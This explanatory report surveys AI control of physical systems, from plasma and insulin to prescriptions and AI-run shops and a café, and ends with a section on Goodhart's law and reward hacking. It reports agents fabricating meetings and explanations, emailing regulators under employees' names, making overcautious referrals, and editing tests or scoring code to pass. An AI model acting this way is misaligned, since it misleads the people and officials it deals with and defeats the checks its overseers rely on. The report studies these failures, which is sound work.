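| Predicting bursts of energy from the plasma's edge | It estimates the risk and passes the estimate to a separate controller | 2 ms |
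| Suppressing waves that fast particles cause | It estimates the strength of the waves, and a simple formula sets the beam power | About 5 ms |
| Matching a target profile of density and rotation | It supplies a simplified picture of the plasma, and an optimiser sets the beams, microwaves and gas | 20 ms |

Tearing modes are the best example of how a network's speed and ability to predict could help. In a tearing mode, the magnetic field breaks and rejoins in a way that lets heat leak out. An ordinary controller can detect one only after it has started. In one experiment, the network predicted a tearing mode about 200 milliseconds ahead. The mirrors that aim the microwaves take roughly 100 milliseconds to have an effect, so a 200-millisecond warning leaves time to prevent the instability. If the predicted risk goes above 10%, one microwave source turns from its normal job to the region at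 risk. A second joins it above 20%, and more join as the risk rises further. Anyone can read this rule, but how the network arrives at a prediction of 20% remains opaque.

PACMAN sends no command when a controller is missing a measurement it needs, or when two controllers issue conflicting commands. Rothstein and colleagues chose this to protect the machine, but point out that doing nothing can be more dangerous than a bad action. They may later add other default responses, such as a controlled shutdown of the plasma.

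The paper is good evidence that neural networks can control a live tokamak fast enough, but it gives no figure for how much better the plasma performed than under ordinary controllers. It leaves the fuller results to separate papers on each experiment. Next Step Fusion, a company in Luxembourg, trained a controller in a digital replica of DIII-D and then let it run some of the real machine's magnetic coils for nine successful discharges (pulses of plasma). Its chief executive told NS Energy that the company wouldn't claim an improvement before peer review.

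### Language models in an office and a simulated wheat field

The controllers described so far are all networks trained for one job. General-purpose language models have a much shorter record with physical equipment. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reviews 66 peer-reviewed studies of language models in heating, ventilation and air conditioning, published between 2023 and March 2026. Only 15 were mainly about control. Of those, 12 took place entirely in simulation, one used past data from a commercial building, and two came from Office-in-the-Loop, a single programme in a real office. Researchers in one of the studies called their work on a hospital's chillers a field study, but their methods section shows that they used a simulator calibrated to the plant.

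In the real office, a language model received heat maps of the room, sensor readings and feedback from the occupants, and issued temperature setpoints. The programme reported energy savings of 47.9% when the language model worked without other optimisation tools. The two test periods totalled only about seven and a half weeks, too short to cover a full heating or cooling season, and people remained involved throughout. The figure therefore does not show how much energy the model would save if it controlled the temperature alone for a year.

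Neubauer and colleagues judged none of the 66 studies ready for industry to adopt. They see more immediate value in using language models to tidy up sensor names, search manuals and advise operators. But field results are scarce partly because a real trial needs an office full of sensors, months of access and willing occupants, while a simulator needs only a computer. The most common models in these studies were GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and much stronger ones now exist. The small number of tests on real heating systems is therefore weak evidence about how well today's models would do.

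Farming is slower than heating a building, and a farmer can't take back fertiliser once it is in the soil. Kaushik, Tan and Yu (2026), in *Toward Self-Adaptive Physical AI*, gave language model agents control of a simulated wheat field for a 241-day season. The agents could apply nitrogen, phosphorus, potassium or water, or do nothing. There were four agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. One summarised the state of the field, one proposed an action, one checked the amount, and one reviewed the outcome and gave the others feedback. Ordinary code blocked any invalid action. A run took 964 calls to the model, which is practical for a wheat field but would be far too slow for a tokamak.

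Kaushik and colleagues mainly compared the system with a network they had trained by reinforcement learning in the same simulator, using one year's weather at one site in the northern United States. They tested both systems at that site and at a second one with a different climate and soil, using another year's weather.

| Conditions | Controller | Yield (kg per hectare) | Nitrogen (kg per hectare) | Irrigation (cm) |
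|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in the network's training | Trained network | 5,976 | 554 | 141 |
| Same as in the network's training | Language model agents | 4,152 | 68 | 21 |
| New weather, place and soil | Trained network | 110 | 632 | 113 |
| New weather, place and soil | Language model agents | 6,519 | 98 | 28.5 |

In the original conditions, the agents harvested 31% less wheat than the network but used about an eighth of the nitrogen and a seventh of the water. Kaushik and colleagues describe the two as comparable, but which did better depends on the prices of wheat, nitrogen and water. To grow an extra 1.8 tonnes of wheat per hectare, the network used 486 more kilograms of nitrogen and covered the field with another 1.2 metres of water, which suggests that its training barely penalised the use of either.

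In the second location, the agents did far better. The network's harvest collapsed because of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a model meets and those it was trained or tested on. The size of the collapse probably reflects this network's narrow training more than a weakness of trained networks in general. A wheat network trained under varied conditions, as Boitel and Zhang's heating network was, would probably have lost less. The test also covers only one season in each location, in a simulator that leaves out much of what can happen to a real crop.

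### Automated insulin delivery

The strongest evidence on automatic control comes from people with diabetes. In type 1 diabetes, the body makes little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar. Too little insulin leaves blood sugar high, which damages organs over the years, and too much can make it low enough within hours to cause confusion, seizures or death. In an automated system, a sensor under the skin measures glucose and a controller sets how much insulin a pump delivers. These controllers are specialised dosing algorithms, and many contain no neural network, so trials of them measure the value of automatic control more than that of modern AI.

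Most of the devices are hybrids. They adjust the background supply of insulin, but users enter the carbohydrate in each meal, and the device needs some personal dose settings to start. The bionic pancreas, from Beta Bionics, needs only the user's body weight to start and adapts from there. Users report only whether a meal contains their usual amount of carbohydrate, more or less. Neither the patient nor the clinician can change a dose or order an extra one through the device. They can only raise or lower its glucose target of 120 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) by 10 mg/dL.

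*Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes* (Russell, Beck and Damiano, 2022) tested the device on 326 people aged 6 to 79 at 16 American centres. The researchers randomly assigned 219 of them to the device and 107 to standard care for 13 weeks. Standard care was the person's existing insulin treatment plus a continuous glucose monitor, and 30% of this group already had a hybrid system. The main outcome was HbA1c, the share of a blood protein that has sugar attached, which reflects average blood sugar over roughly the past three months.

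| Outcome | Bionic pancreas | Standard care |
|---|---|---|
| Average HbA1c, start to finish | 7.9% to 7.3% | 7.7% to 7.7% |
| Average time in the target range (70 to 180 mg/dL), before and during the trial | 51% to 65% | 51% to 54% |
| Median time below 54 mg/dL, before and during the trial | 0.2% to 0.3% | 0.2% to 0.2% |
| Severe low-sugar events | 10, in 10 people | 3, in 2 people |
| Severe events per 100 person-years | 17.7 | 10.8 |

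After adjustment for differences at the start, HbA1c was 0.5 percentage points lower with the device than in the comparison group (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 0.6). Time in range rose by 14 percentage points among people with the device and by 3 points among people who continued their usual treatment while being monitored in the study. The device therefore accounts for about 11 points of the increase, or 2.6 hours a day. A before-and-after figure without the comparison group would have overstated this benefit by about a quarter.

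The trial recorded 13 severe lows, in which a person needs someone else's help, too few to show whether the device changes the risk of having one. The difference in the table was not statistically significant ($P = 0.39$), and a rough calculation that treats the events as independent gives a 95% interval for the rate with the device of less than half to about six times the standard-care rate. Sensor readings are more reassuring because there are far more of them. The adjusted difference in time below 54 mg/dL was 0.0 percentage points, and the interval excludes an increase of more than about 0.04 points.

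Russell and colleagues also counted 214 episodes of high blood sugar in the device group and 2 in the other, but these counts aren't comparable. Nearly all the episodes in the device group came from failures of the infusion set, the part that carries insulin from the pump into the body, and the protocol required reports of these failures only from people with the device. The device group spent less time with high blood sugar overall. Still, the right dose doesn't help if a blocked tube keeps it from reaching the body. Two children had long periods of high blood sugar even though the device was giving the most insulin its algorithms allowed, and they were prescribed an additional long-acting insulin.

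The device group also needed more human help. It had 64 unscheduled visits, compared with 12 in a group half the size. A US government institute was a main funder of the trial, but two of the trial's designers were employees and shareholders of Beta Bionics.

After the trial, 90 of the 107 people in standard care switched to the device for another 13 weeks. *Review wetenschappelijk congres American Diabetes Association*, a Dutch review of a diabetes congress, reports that their HbA1c fell and their time in range rose. One adult had two episodes of severe low blood sugar during standard care and two more with the device.

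These results don't show that taking control away from patients and clinicians is better than sharing it with them. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* (2025) combines seven randomised trials of Control-IQ, a hybrid system. Time in range was 11.75 percentage points higher and HbA1c 0.38 points lower with the hybrid than with standard therapy. The bionic pancreas did about as well on time in range and perhaps slightly better on HbA1c, though against a different comparison group. Most of the gain seems to come from frequent automatic adjustment, which both systems provide. The bionic pancreas's extra authority mainly spares people from counting carbohydrates and tuning settings, apparently without raising their average blood sugar.

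Newer trials also favour automation. In *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes* (2025), researchers at 32 centres compared a hybrid system from Medtronic with daily injections over six months. Among the 110 people who started with an HbA1c above 8%, the system lowered it by 0.7 percentage points more than injections did. For the other 142, who had less room to improve their HbA1c, the researchers compared time with glucose below 70 mg/dL, which was 4.8 percentage points lower with the system. Wilmot, Beltrand and colleagues (2026), in *Tubeless automated insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in children and adults*, concluded that moving straight from injections to an automated pump works and raises no safety concerns. They recorded 39 adverse events with the pump and three without it, and judged the two serious ones unrelated to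 the device. The pump's manufacturer, Insulet, funded the trial.

In type 2 diabetes, where the body still makes some insulin but responds poorly to it, the reported gains are larger. Ali, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes*, combined ten randomised trials with 786 adults and found that time in the normal blood sugar range was an average of 22 percentage points higher with automated delivery, or over five hours a day. The trials were small, averaging fewer than 80 people each. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes a trial of a fully automated system in 26 adults on dialysis, who each spent 20 days with it and 20 days on their usual treatment. Time in range was 15 points higher with the system. One severe episode of low blood sugar occurred during the automated period, while the algorithm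 wasn't running.

Sequel Med Tech's *Sequel Presents Pivotal Trial of the twiist™ Automated Insulin Delivery System* (2026) reports a similar gain of 16 points in 307 adults with type 2 diabetes. All of them received the device, and the company compared them only with their own earlier readings, so some of the gain may be the kind of improvement that Russell and colleagues saw in people without a device.

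Automated systems for type 1 diabetes still rely on users to announce meals and exercise, as Isaacs (2026) explains in *Diabetes Dialogue*, and even the bionic pancreas needs meal announcements. The charity Breakthrough T1D has led work on a new consensus framework that defines what a fully automated system must achieve, whatever technology it uses. *Assessing the efficacy, safety and utility of fully closed-loop insulin delivery* describes a larger planned test of full automation, a 26-week randomised trial in 224 adults with type 2 diabetes.

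### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing AI on a different medical decision, whether a patient should continue to receive a drug. A patient who already has a prescription answers clinical questions online, and a system from the health technology company Doctronic reviews the prescription history. If the system finds the renewal appropriate, it can send the renewal directly to a pharmacy. The pilot began around the start of 2026. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes it as the first known American effort to rely solely on AI for renewals.

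The state limits the system to renewing prescriptions for 190 common drugs, excluding pain medication, ADHD drugs and injections. The system can't start a new prescription or change a treatment plan, and it passes uncertain cases to a doctor. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which the system is meant to handle that class alone. These reviews would catch frequent mistakes but could easily miss rare ones, since the true error rate could still be about 1% even if all 250 renewals were correct.

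A doctor reviewed every recommendation behind the results so far, so the AI didn't yet have operational control. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases during the first five months and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommendations to renew and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the remaining 9%. They considered 31% of the referrals overcautious.

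Out of 1,000 requests, the system would recommend about 720 renewals, and a doctor would want to know more before approving about 65 of them. Many of the missing tests might have come back normal, so this doesn't mean 65 patients would be harmed. But the 91% could also be too high, because the doctors judged each case from information the AI had gathered and might not notice a question it had failed to ask. They were also reviewing a recommendation, which is easier to accept than to reach independently. The published results include no comparison with how often two doctors agree on a renewal, and no record of what happened to patients afterwards.

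Doctronic earlier told Utah's regulators that its AI matched doctors' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. The company reviewed those cases itself, and urgent care is a different task from renewing a long-term prescription, so the 91% figure is more relevant.

Utah's Medical Licensing Board learned of the agreement only after the launch. In April 2026 it asked the state to suspend the pilot, arguing that a renewal requires a fresh clinical judgement about doses, side effects and drug interactions. The state's AI office replied that doctors were still reviewing every recommendation. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws technically don't allow AI to handle prescriptions. But Utah officials waived the requirements, and the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

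It isn't clear who would be liable for a harmful renewal. Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds the system to the same standard as a physician, but insurance only helps pay a claim once someone has established who is responsible. Michelle Mello, a health policy researcher at Stanford, says the contract is unclear about Doctronic's accountability if a prescribing error injures a patient. She also warns that a supplier may be able to change an AI system substantially after its approval without the same scrutiny. Both problems would become more serious once the reviews end, because doctors would no longer approve individual renewals.

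## What happened when models were put in charge of shops and cafés?

Three live experiments have put general-purpose language models in charge of a small shop at Anthropic's offices, a store in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that gives AI agents real businesses and studies what they do, was involved in all three. The job is broader than that of the controllers in cooling plants and insulin pumps, which adjust a few settings towards a measurable target. A shop manager has to decide what to sell, whom to hire and when to refuse a customer, and deal with customers, staff, suppliers and officials who all have their own aims.

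### Project Vend

In 2025 Anthropic put an agent nicknamed Claudius, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and a self-checkout tablet. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices, kept notes on the shop's money and dealt with customers, nearly all of them Anthropic employees, over Slack. It had less authority than it appeared to have, because its email tool couldn't send real emails and Andon Labs, which restocked the shelves, also played the wholesaler without telling the agent.

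The shop lost money. Its steepest loss came when Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes and sold them for less than they had cost. The cubes had become a craze after an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten one. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that sell online for $15, the agent replied that it would keep the request in mind. For a while it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. It offered Anthropic employees a 25% discount even though, as one of them pointed out, they were 99% of its customers. Claudius then announced an end to discount codes but began offering them again within days.

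The same agent refused orders for sensitive items and requests for help making harmful substances. Safety training probably covers such requests, while a request for a discount on a cube looks like an ordinary chance to help. Anthropic suspects that training Claude as a helpful assistant made it far too willing to agree to what customers asked for.

On 31 March, Claudius described a conversation with Sarah, a person at Andon Labs who didn't exist. The next morning, it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected, it tried to email Anthropic's security team many times. Its notes then recorded a meeting with security that never took place, where it had supposedly learned that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. After giving employees this false explanation, it went back to normal. Anthropic, which had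 trained the model and could read its notes, doesn't know what triggered the episode or how it ended.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which weekly losses became rare. The project moved to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and added branches in New York and London. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, browse suppliers' websites and collect payment before placing an order. It still couldn't pay for anything itself, because Anthropic wanted a person to check every purchase.

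Anthropic counts mandatory procedures among the changes that helped most. In the first phase, Claudius answered requests for new products with low prices and optimistic delivery dates. In the second phase, its instructions required it to check both with its research tools before quoting. Prices went up and waits got longer, but the quotes were more realistic.

Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash that acted as chief executive, set sales targets and ruled on financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and a refund gives up the whole price rather than part of it. Cash refused over a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently and approved about eight times as many. That ratio doesn't prove much by itself, since some of the requests may have been reasonable, but Anthropic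 thinks the shop may have started making money despite Cash.

Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses. Suppose Claudius wrongly decides to give money away in 20% of cases. A reviewer with unrelated weaknesses that misses a fifth of those mistakes would let them through in 4% of all cases, while a reviewer with the same weakness would let through nearly all 20%. A checklist makes the agent look up a fact, such as what the item cost, that doesn't depend on the model's tendency to please. Cash also made an arithmetic error in a message that put revenue at $2,649.20 against a quarterly target of $15,000. It gave the remaining gap as $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too low. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. This continued until Anthropic gave them firmer instructions.

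A third agent, which only designed and ordered custom merchandise, did better. Anthropic credits the clear separation between this agent's job and Claudius's, so adding agents wasn't a mistake in itself. It is hard to say how much any single change contributed, because Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions over the same months, and its employees were also getting tired of haggling.

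One engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Cash drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. The engineer would buy the onions elsewhere, and the two sides would settle the difference in price. If onions had risen to $0.80 a pound, the shop would have owed the engineer $60. Neither agent noticed that a 1958 American law bans onion contracts of this kind. Cash cancelled the deal after another employee told it about the law.

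A vote on what to call the new chief executive went wrong too. An employee named Mihir suggested "Big Dawg", and a colleague persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that their whole part of the company had voted for it. The colleague then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir". Claudius announced that Mihir himself had been elected chief executive, and the people running the project had to restore Cash to the job.

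People delivered the goods and stacked the shelves throughout, and they also fixed problems like these for the agents. Anthropic later let Wall Street Journal reporters try the shop in their newsroom. The reporters talked the agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*.

### Andon Market

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a store in Cow Hollow, a prosperous part of San Francisco, and put an AI agent called Luna in charge. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and that the company gave it $100,000, a corporate card, internet access and one instruction, to open a store and make a profit. Luna also had email and a phone line, and could see through the security cameras. It chose the stock (books, candles, prints and games), set the prices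 and opening hours, commissioned a mural and selected the staff.

Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) gives the rent as $7,500 a month on a three-year lease, so the $100,000 budget would cover only about 13 months of rent, with nothing left for other expenses. Mediafax's *Experiment. Pe o stradă din San Francisco a fost deschis primul magazin* reports that Luna judged the budget too small, applied for a loan and got it.

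According to Mediafax, Luna needed no approval for its decisions. In other accounts, people decided personnel matters. According to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which relays a Bloomberg report, Andon Labs legally employs all the staff, and its team handles matters such as pay when Luna cancels a shift. The reports are mostly consistent if Luna controlled spending and people handled employment.

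| Decision | Luna's part | Andon Labs' part |
|---|---|---|
| Lease and permits | None reported | Signed the lease and obtained the permits |
| Stock, prices, hours and decoration | Chose, ordered and paid | No prior approval reported |
| Hiring | Advertised, interviewed and chose | Became the legal employer |
| Shifts | Set and cancelled them | Discussed some changes and arranged the pay |
| Dismissal | Recommended it, after a prompt | Reviewed the recommendation and carried it out |

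Luna therefore held operational control over the shop's purchases but not over anyone's job. Fortune (2026) quotes the company's promise that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", followed by "for now". The company backs this promise with guaranteed pay and full legal protections.

Luna's early mistakes were mundane. It ordered too many kinds of scented candle and scheduled too few people for a busy weekend, which it corrected after talking to the team. It also didn't always tell job applicants that it was an AI. When one apologised for not being able to see the interviewer's face because the camera was off, Luna replied that it was an AI and had no face. Mediafax reports that the two people hired knew from the start that their boss would be an AI.

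The dismissal in August attracted far more attention, and headlines gave Luna most of the credit or blame. According to Stan's account, which draws on the conversation logs, the worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. It kept issuing warnings and arranged extra training but took no formal action. Luna recommended parting ways only after Andon Labs asked it to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit.

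Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, thinks the people behind the project led the agent, Luna, to its decision to fire an employee. That seems right, since asking whether someone is still a good fit invites the answer no. The employee's lateness had sometimes kept the store closed for hours, and the employee had also gone out to buy snacks on the company card after Luna withdrew its permission. Lukas Petersson, one of the founders, told reporters that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. Luna then rather quickly recommended a replacement who had missed the first interview.

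The episode is good evidence about memory, but weak evidence about how an AI would treat staff if left alone. Luna applied the existing policy sensibly once someone pointed to it, but nothing in the software made the agent consult it when a worker arrived late. In Project Vend, by contrast, the instructions called for a price check each time a customer asked for a new product, so the agent didn't have to remember that a rule existed.

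The store still loses money. Early on it had lost about $13,000, and Luna estimated that it needed about $500 a day in sales to break even. Rent is about $250 a day. By August the store had made sales but no profit. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays a September report from the local news site SFGate that found no customers and a business "losing money fast". A single visit could fall at a quiet time, but the lack of profit in August also suggests that the store is struggling.

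### The Stockholm café

Andon Café opened on 18 April 2026 with an agent called Mona as manager, initially running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Business Today's *No human here, AI is the boss! Inside Stockholm's unusual cafe* (2026) lists its duties as ordering, finances, supplier contracts, the menu and hiring. Baristas make the coffee and take instructions over Slack. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the agent was told to run a profitable café, be friendly and easygoing, and work out the details itself.

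Mona set up the café well. It arranged electricity and internet, got a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. About 30 people answered its job advertisement, some of them with doctorates, and it interviewed a man who had made coffee for four years. In its first two weeks, the café took in 44,000 kronor, or about $4,659, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*.

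Running the place day to day went much worse. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' post on the first week of stock, when Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook the eggs, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they replied that the eggs would probably explode. Because fresh tomatoes were spoiling, it bought 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the fresh sandwiches. The baristas began displaying such purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame". Mona also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins.

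On other days Mona ordered too little. It repeatedly missed the bakery's deadline for fresh bread, so the baristas took sandwiches off the menu or, as ynet's *הסיוט הגדול הגיע* reports, bought pastries from a supermarket. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blames the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can process at once. When the record of an old order drops out of that window, the agent has no trace of it. This would explain duplicate orders better than the eggs, where the agent failed to connect the food with the kitchen.

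Mona also emailed city regulators in the names of two employees, which PYMNTS calls impersonation. Many official dealings in Sweden require BankID, an identity app tied to a citizen's personal number, and an AI can't have one. ynet describes the agent finding ways around this requirement, so Mona may well have used the employees' names because it had no BankID. An employee whose name is on a letter to an authority can be held responsible for its contents.

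Reports of the café's starting budget differ. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026), carrying an Associated Press story from May, put it at just over $21,000, with less than $5,000 left and much of the rest spent on one-time setup costs. Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) reports a larger budget, shown on a screen in the café during a visit in June. The screen listed 18,486 kronor remaining out of 300,000, a loss of 94%. ynet reports that under Gemini the agent spent about $38,000 and took in $9,000, and the $29,000 difference roughly matches the loss shown on the screen. Andon Labs may have added money after May, though none of these reports mentions it.

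By June the company had switched Mona to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to compare how the two models ran the business. The barista found the new version much fussier. It wanted stock counted down to the box and asked why a table hadn't ordered cinnamon buns. When the reporter asked for a bun, there were none because Mona hadn't ordered any, and most of the menu was unavailable. Mona also booked an event for 150 people without telling the staff, and arranged a delivery for 5 a.m. on a Sunday when the driver had no key or door code. A woman from Andon Labs who lives nearby looks after the till and the technical side but rarely comes in, so the baristas fix most of the problems. One of them told the Swedish press that it would have been very hard for Mona to manage without him there to put things right.

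The switch reduced the wild ordering, according to ynet. But the café had already bought its equipment and far more gloves than it could use, so spending would probably have fallen under either model. The initial curiosity about the café was also fading, so sales aren't a fair way to compare the two models.

By November the agent had gone to the opposite extreme. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026) reports that Mona stopped buying pastries and fresh food over the summer because unsold items were being thrown away. The only food left was a wrapped chocolate ball that keeps at room temperature. Office workers and families came in at lunchtime, asked for something to eat and left. The café's accounts record the cost of a discarded pastry but not the lost sale when a customer walks out, which may be why cutting the food looked sensible to an agent that manages from records.

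Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* that the café gets fewer than ten purchases on most days. It took in an average of about 3,100 kronor a day in its first two weeks, and ten purchases at a generous 100 kronor each would bring in less than a third of that. On many days, the fees for running the model equal or exceed the café's takings, even before wages, rent and coffee.

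### Publicity or measurement?

Barmann calls Andon Market a stunt with no clear purpose beyond marketing the startup behind it, but says it could be a sign of what ordinary businesses will do. The founders reply, in a post quoted by Observer, that they have no plans for a chain of AI-run stores. They expect such businesses to come anyway and want to be first to run one while monitoring every interaction, "benchmarking how much autonomy an A.I. can responsibly hold". Petersson has said on a podcast that the company's vision is "to automate everything" and that the failures help measure how far off that is.

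Both descriptions can be true. A firm that sells its expertise in AI agents gains from the coverage whether or not the café makes money, and it can afford losses that would close a normal shop. Its observations can still be accurate, and the company has published plenty that is unflattering. But the publicity distorts the sales figures, because people come to see the AI. Andon Labs' *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's voice 13 days after the opening, acknowledges that novelty brings people in only once. The experiments also raise a question of consent. Anthropic's employees knew what they were dealing with, and the baristas knew who had hired them, but the officials who received emails under a false name hadn't agreed to take part.

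One drawback of using a live shop as a benchmark is that it runs only once. Nobody opened a second café on the same street with the same money and a human manager, and plenty of new cafés with human managers lose money in their first year. All three businesses lost money at the start. Even if they were independent cases, which they aren't, a true failure rate of only 37% would produce three losses out of three about one time in twenty. So we can't use these results to estimate how often an AI manager fails. The models involved are also already some way behind the best.

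Single cases are enough to show that an agent can find a tradesman, obtain a permit and hire a competent barista, and that it can also lose its own attendance policy or write to the authorities in someone else's name. The failures that recurred under different conditions are more informative. Claudius went back to discounts it had just abolished, Luna lost its attendance policy and Mona reordered items it already had. This happened with models from two companies and in three kinds of business, which suggests that the agents' memory systems were at fault more than any one model. The profit figures are harder to interpret because they reflect an unknown amount of human intervention. A log of every time a person corrected an order, stopped a contract or went out to buy bread would be better evidence of how much autonomy the agents could handle than the balance displayed on the café's wall.

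## What happens when the model improves the wrong thing?

An improvement loop keeps raising its metric even when that no longer helps the owner, as may have happened when the Stockholm café stopped buying food to avoid waste. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that statistical measures tend to become unreliable once policymakers steer by them. A model that tries hundreds of ideas a year is much more likely to come across the worst gaps between the metric and the goal than a human manager who tries a few.

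### Why a stronger search finds bigger errors

The metric can be written as

$$M = V + E,$$

where $V$ is an option's true value to the owner and $E$ is whatever the metric gets wrong about it. Suppose a building's owner scores a controller on the energy costs it saves, but also cares about comfort and fresh air. The controller could make four changes, with these invented weekly values:

| Change | True value $V$ | Error $E$ | Metric $M$ |
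|---|---|---|---|
| Start the heating later on mild days | $30 | +$5 | $35 |
| Stop heating and cooling the same room at once | $45 | −$5 | $40 |
| Keep the meeting rooms at 17 degrees | $10 | +$50 | $60 |
| Halve the supply of fresh air | −$40 | +$120 | $80 |

A weak search that finds only the first two changes picks the double heating and cooling, which really is the best of the four. A stronger search finds all four, picks the cut in fresh air and leaves the owner $40 a week worse off. The average error in the table is $42.50, but the error for the cut in fresh air is $120, because a large error is one way to get a high score.

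Lucky measurements inflate a winner's score in the same way, but the luck tends to disappear on a retest. Halving the fresh air, however, saves $80 on the energy bill in every retest.

The harm depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose true value $V$ and error $E$ vary independently, each following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring of 10 options then scores about 2.2 on average, half of it true value and half error. The best-scoring of 1,000 scores about 4.6, split the same way. The gap between metric and value grows from about 1.1 to 2.3, but true value grows by the same amount, so the owner still gains from the longer search.

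A longer search can give a worse result if the metric has a few very large errors. Suppose the metric is exact except that one option in 1,000 exploits a loophole that adds 20 points to its score. A search of 10 options has a 1% chance of finding such an option, a search of 700 has a 50% chance, and a search of 5,000 is almost certain to find one. That option then outscores every real improvement, even if its true value is no better than that of an option picked at random. A loop that worked well for one night can therefore go wrong when the owner leaves it running for a month, even if the model and the metric stay the same.

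### Where the error comes from

An incomplete metric leaves out something the owner cares about. For example, the café's accounts left out lost sales, and Project Vend's discounts fell while refunds tripled. The owner can add the missing item, but noticing that it's missing is usually the hard part.

An agent may also be able to tamper with a metric that covers everything that matters. DeBardeleben's agent could make a failed simulation "finish" by loosening the test for success. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports real cases from software tasks where models changed the tests or the scoring code, or obtained the existing answer that the testers used to check their work. Adding more items to a score doesn't help if the agent can change the score directly. Karpathy's autoresearch addresses this by forbidding the agent to edit the file that computes the score.

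Finally, improving a metric can give the owner what they want while harming other people. For example, a model can raise a shop's profit by deceiving suppliers or fixing prices with a competitor. The owner then has much less reason to correct the problem.

### How often agents cheat on tasks

A model is reward hacking when it gets a high score without doing the job the score was meant to measure. According to NIST, the American standards institute, if a reinforcement learning task has a loophole that earns a high reward, training can push the model towards the loophole instead of the intended solution.

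The latest figures come from the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which the AI security company Gray Swan (2026) launched on 1 December. Its reward hacking test measures how often agents exploit a weakness in the objective or the scoring to get a good result without completing the task. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash across 25 scenarios. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs, and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. Gray Swan also does private evaluations for AI labs, but says it pays for the public ones itself and keeps full editorial control.

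Gray Swan says these scenarios resemble operational work. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes its view that agents meet such chances to cheat "many times a day in ordinary work", but doesn't list the scenarios. The claim is more convincing for some kinds of cheating than for others. NIST's term "solution contamination" covers agents that solve a test with information they wouldn't have in the setting the test imitates. That spoils a test, but an agent that found the answer in an old maintenance log would be useful to a plant engineer. Tampering with a check carries over to operational work much more directly, since an agent that edits a test to make it pass might also edit an alarm threshold. A network trained for one job, like the controllers at the Fadhili gas plant, has no file to edit, but it can still learn to exploit a badly placed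 sensor.

If the rates did carry over, an agent with 50 opportunities to cheat each day would cheat at least once on about one day in three even at the lowest rate, 0.8%, and on nearly nine days in ten at 4.1%. This estimate assumes that the opportunities are independent and as tempting as Gray Swan's scenarios, but most routine work is probably less tempting than a scenario built to measure cheating.

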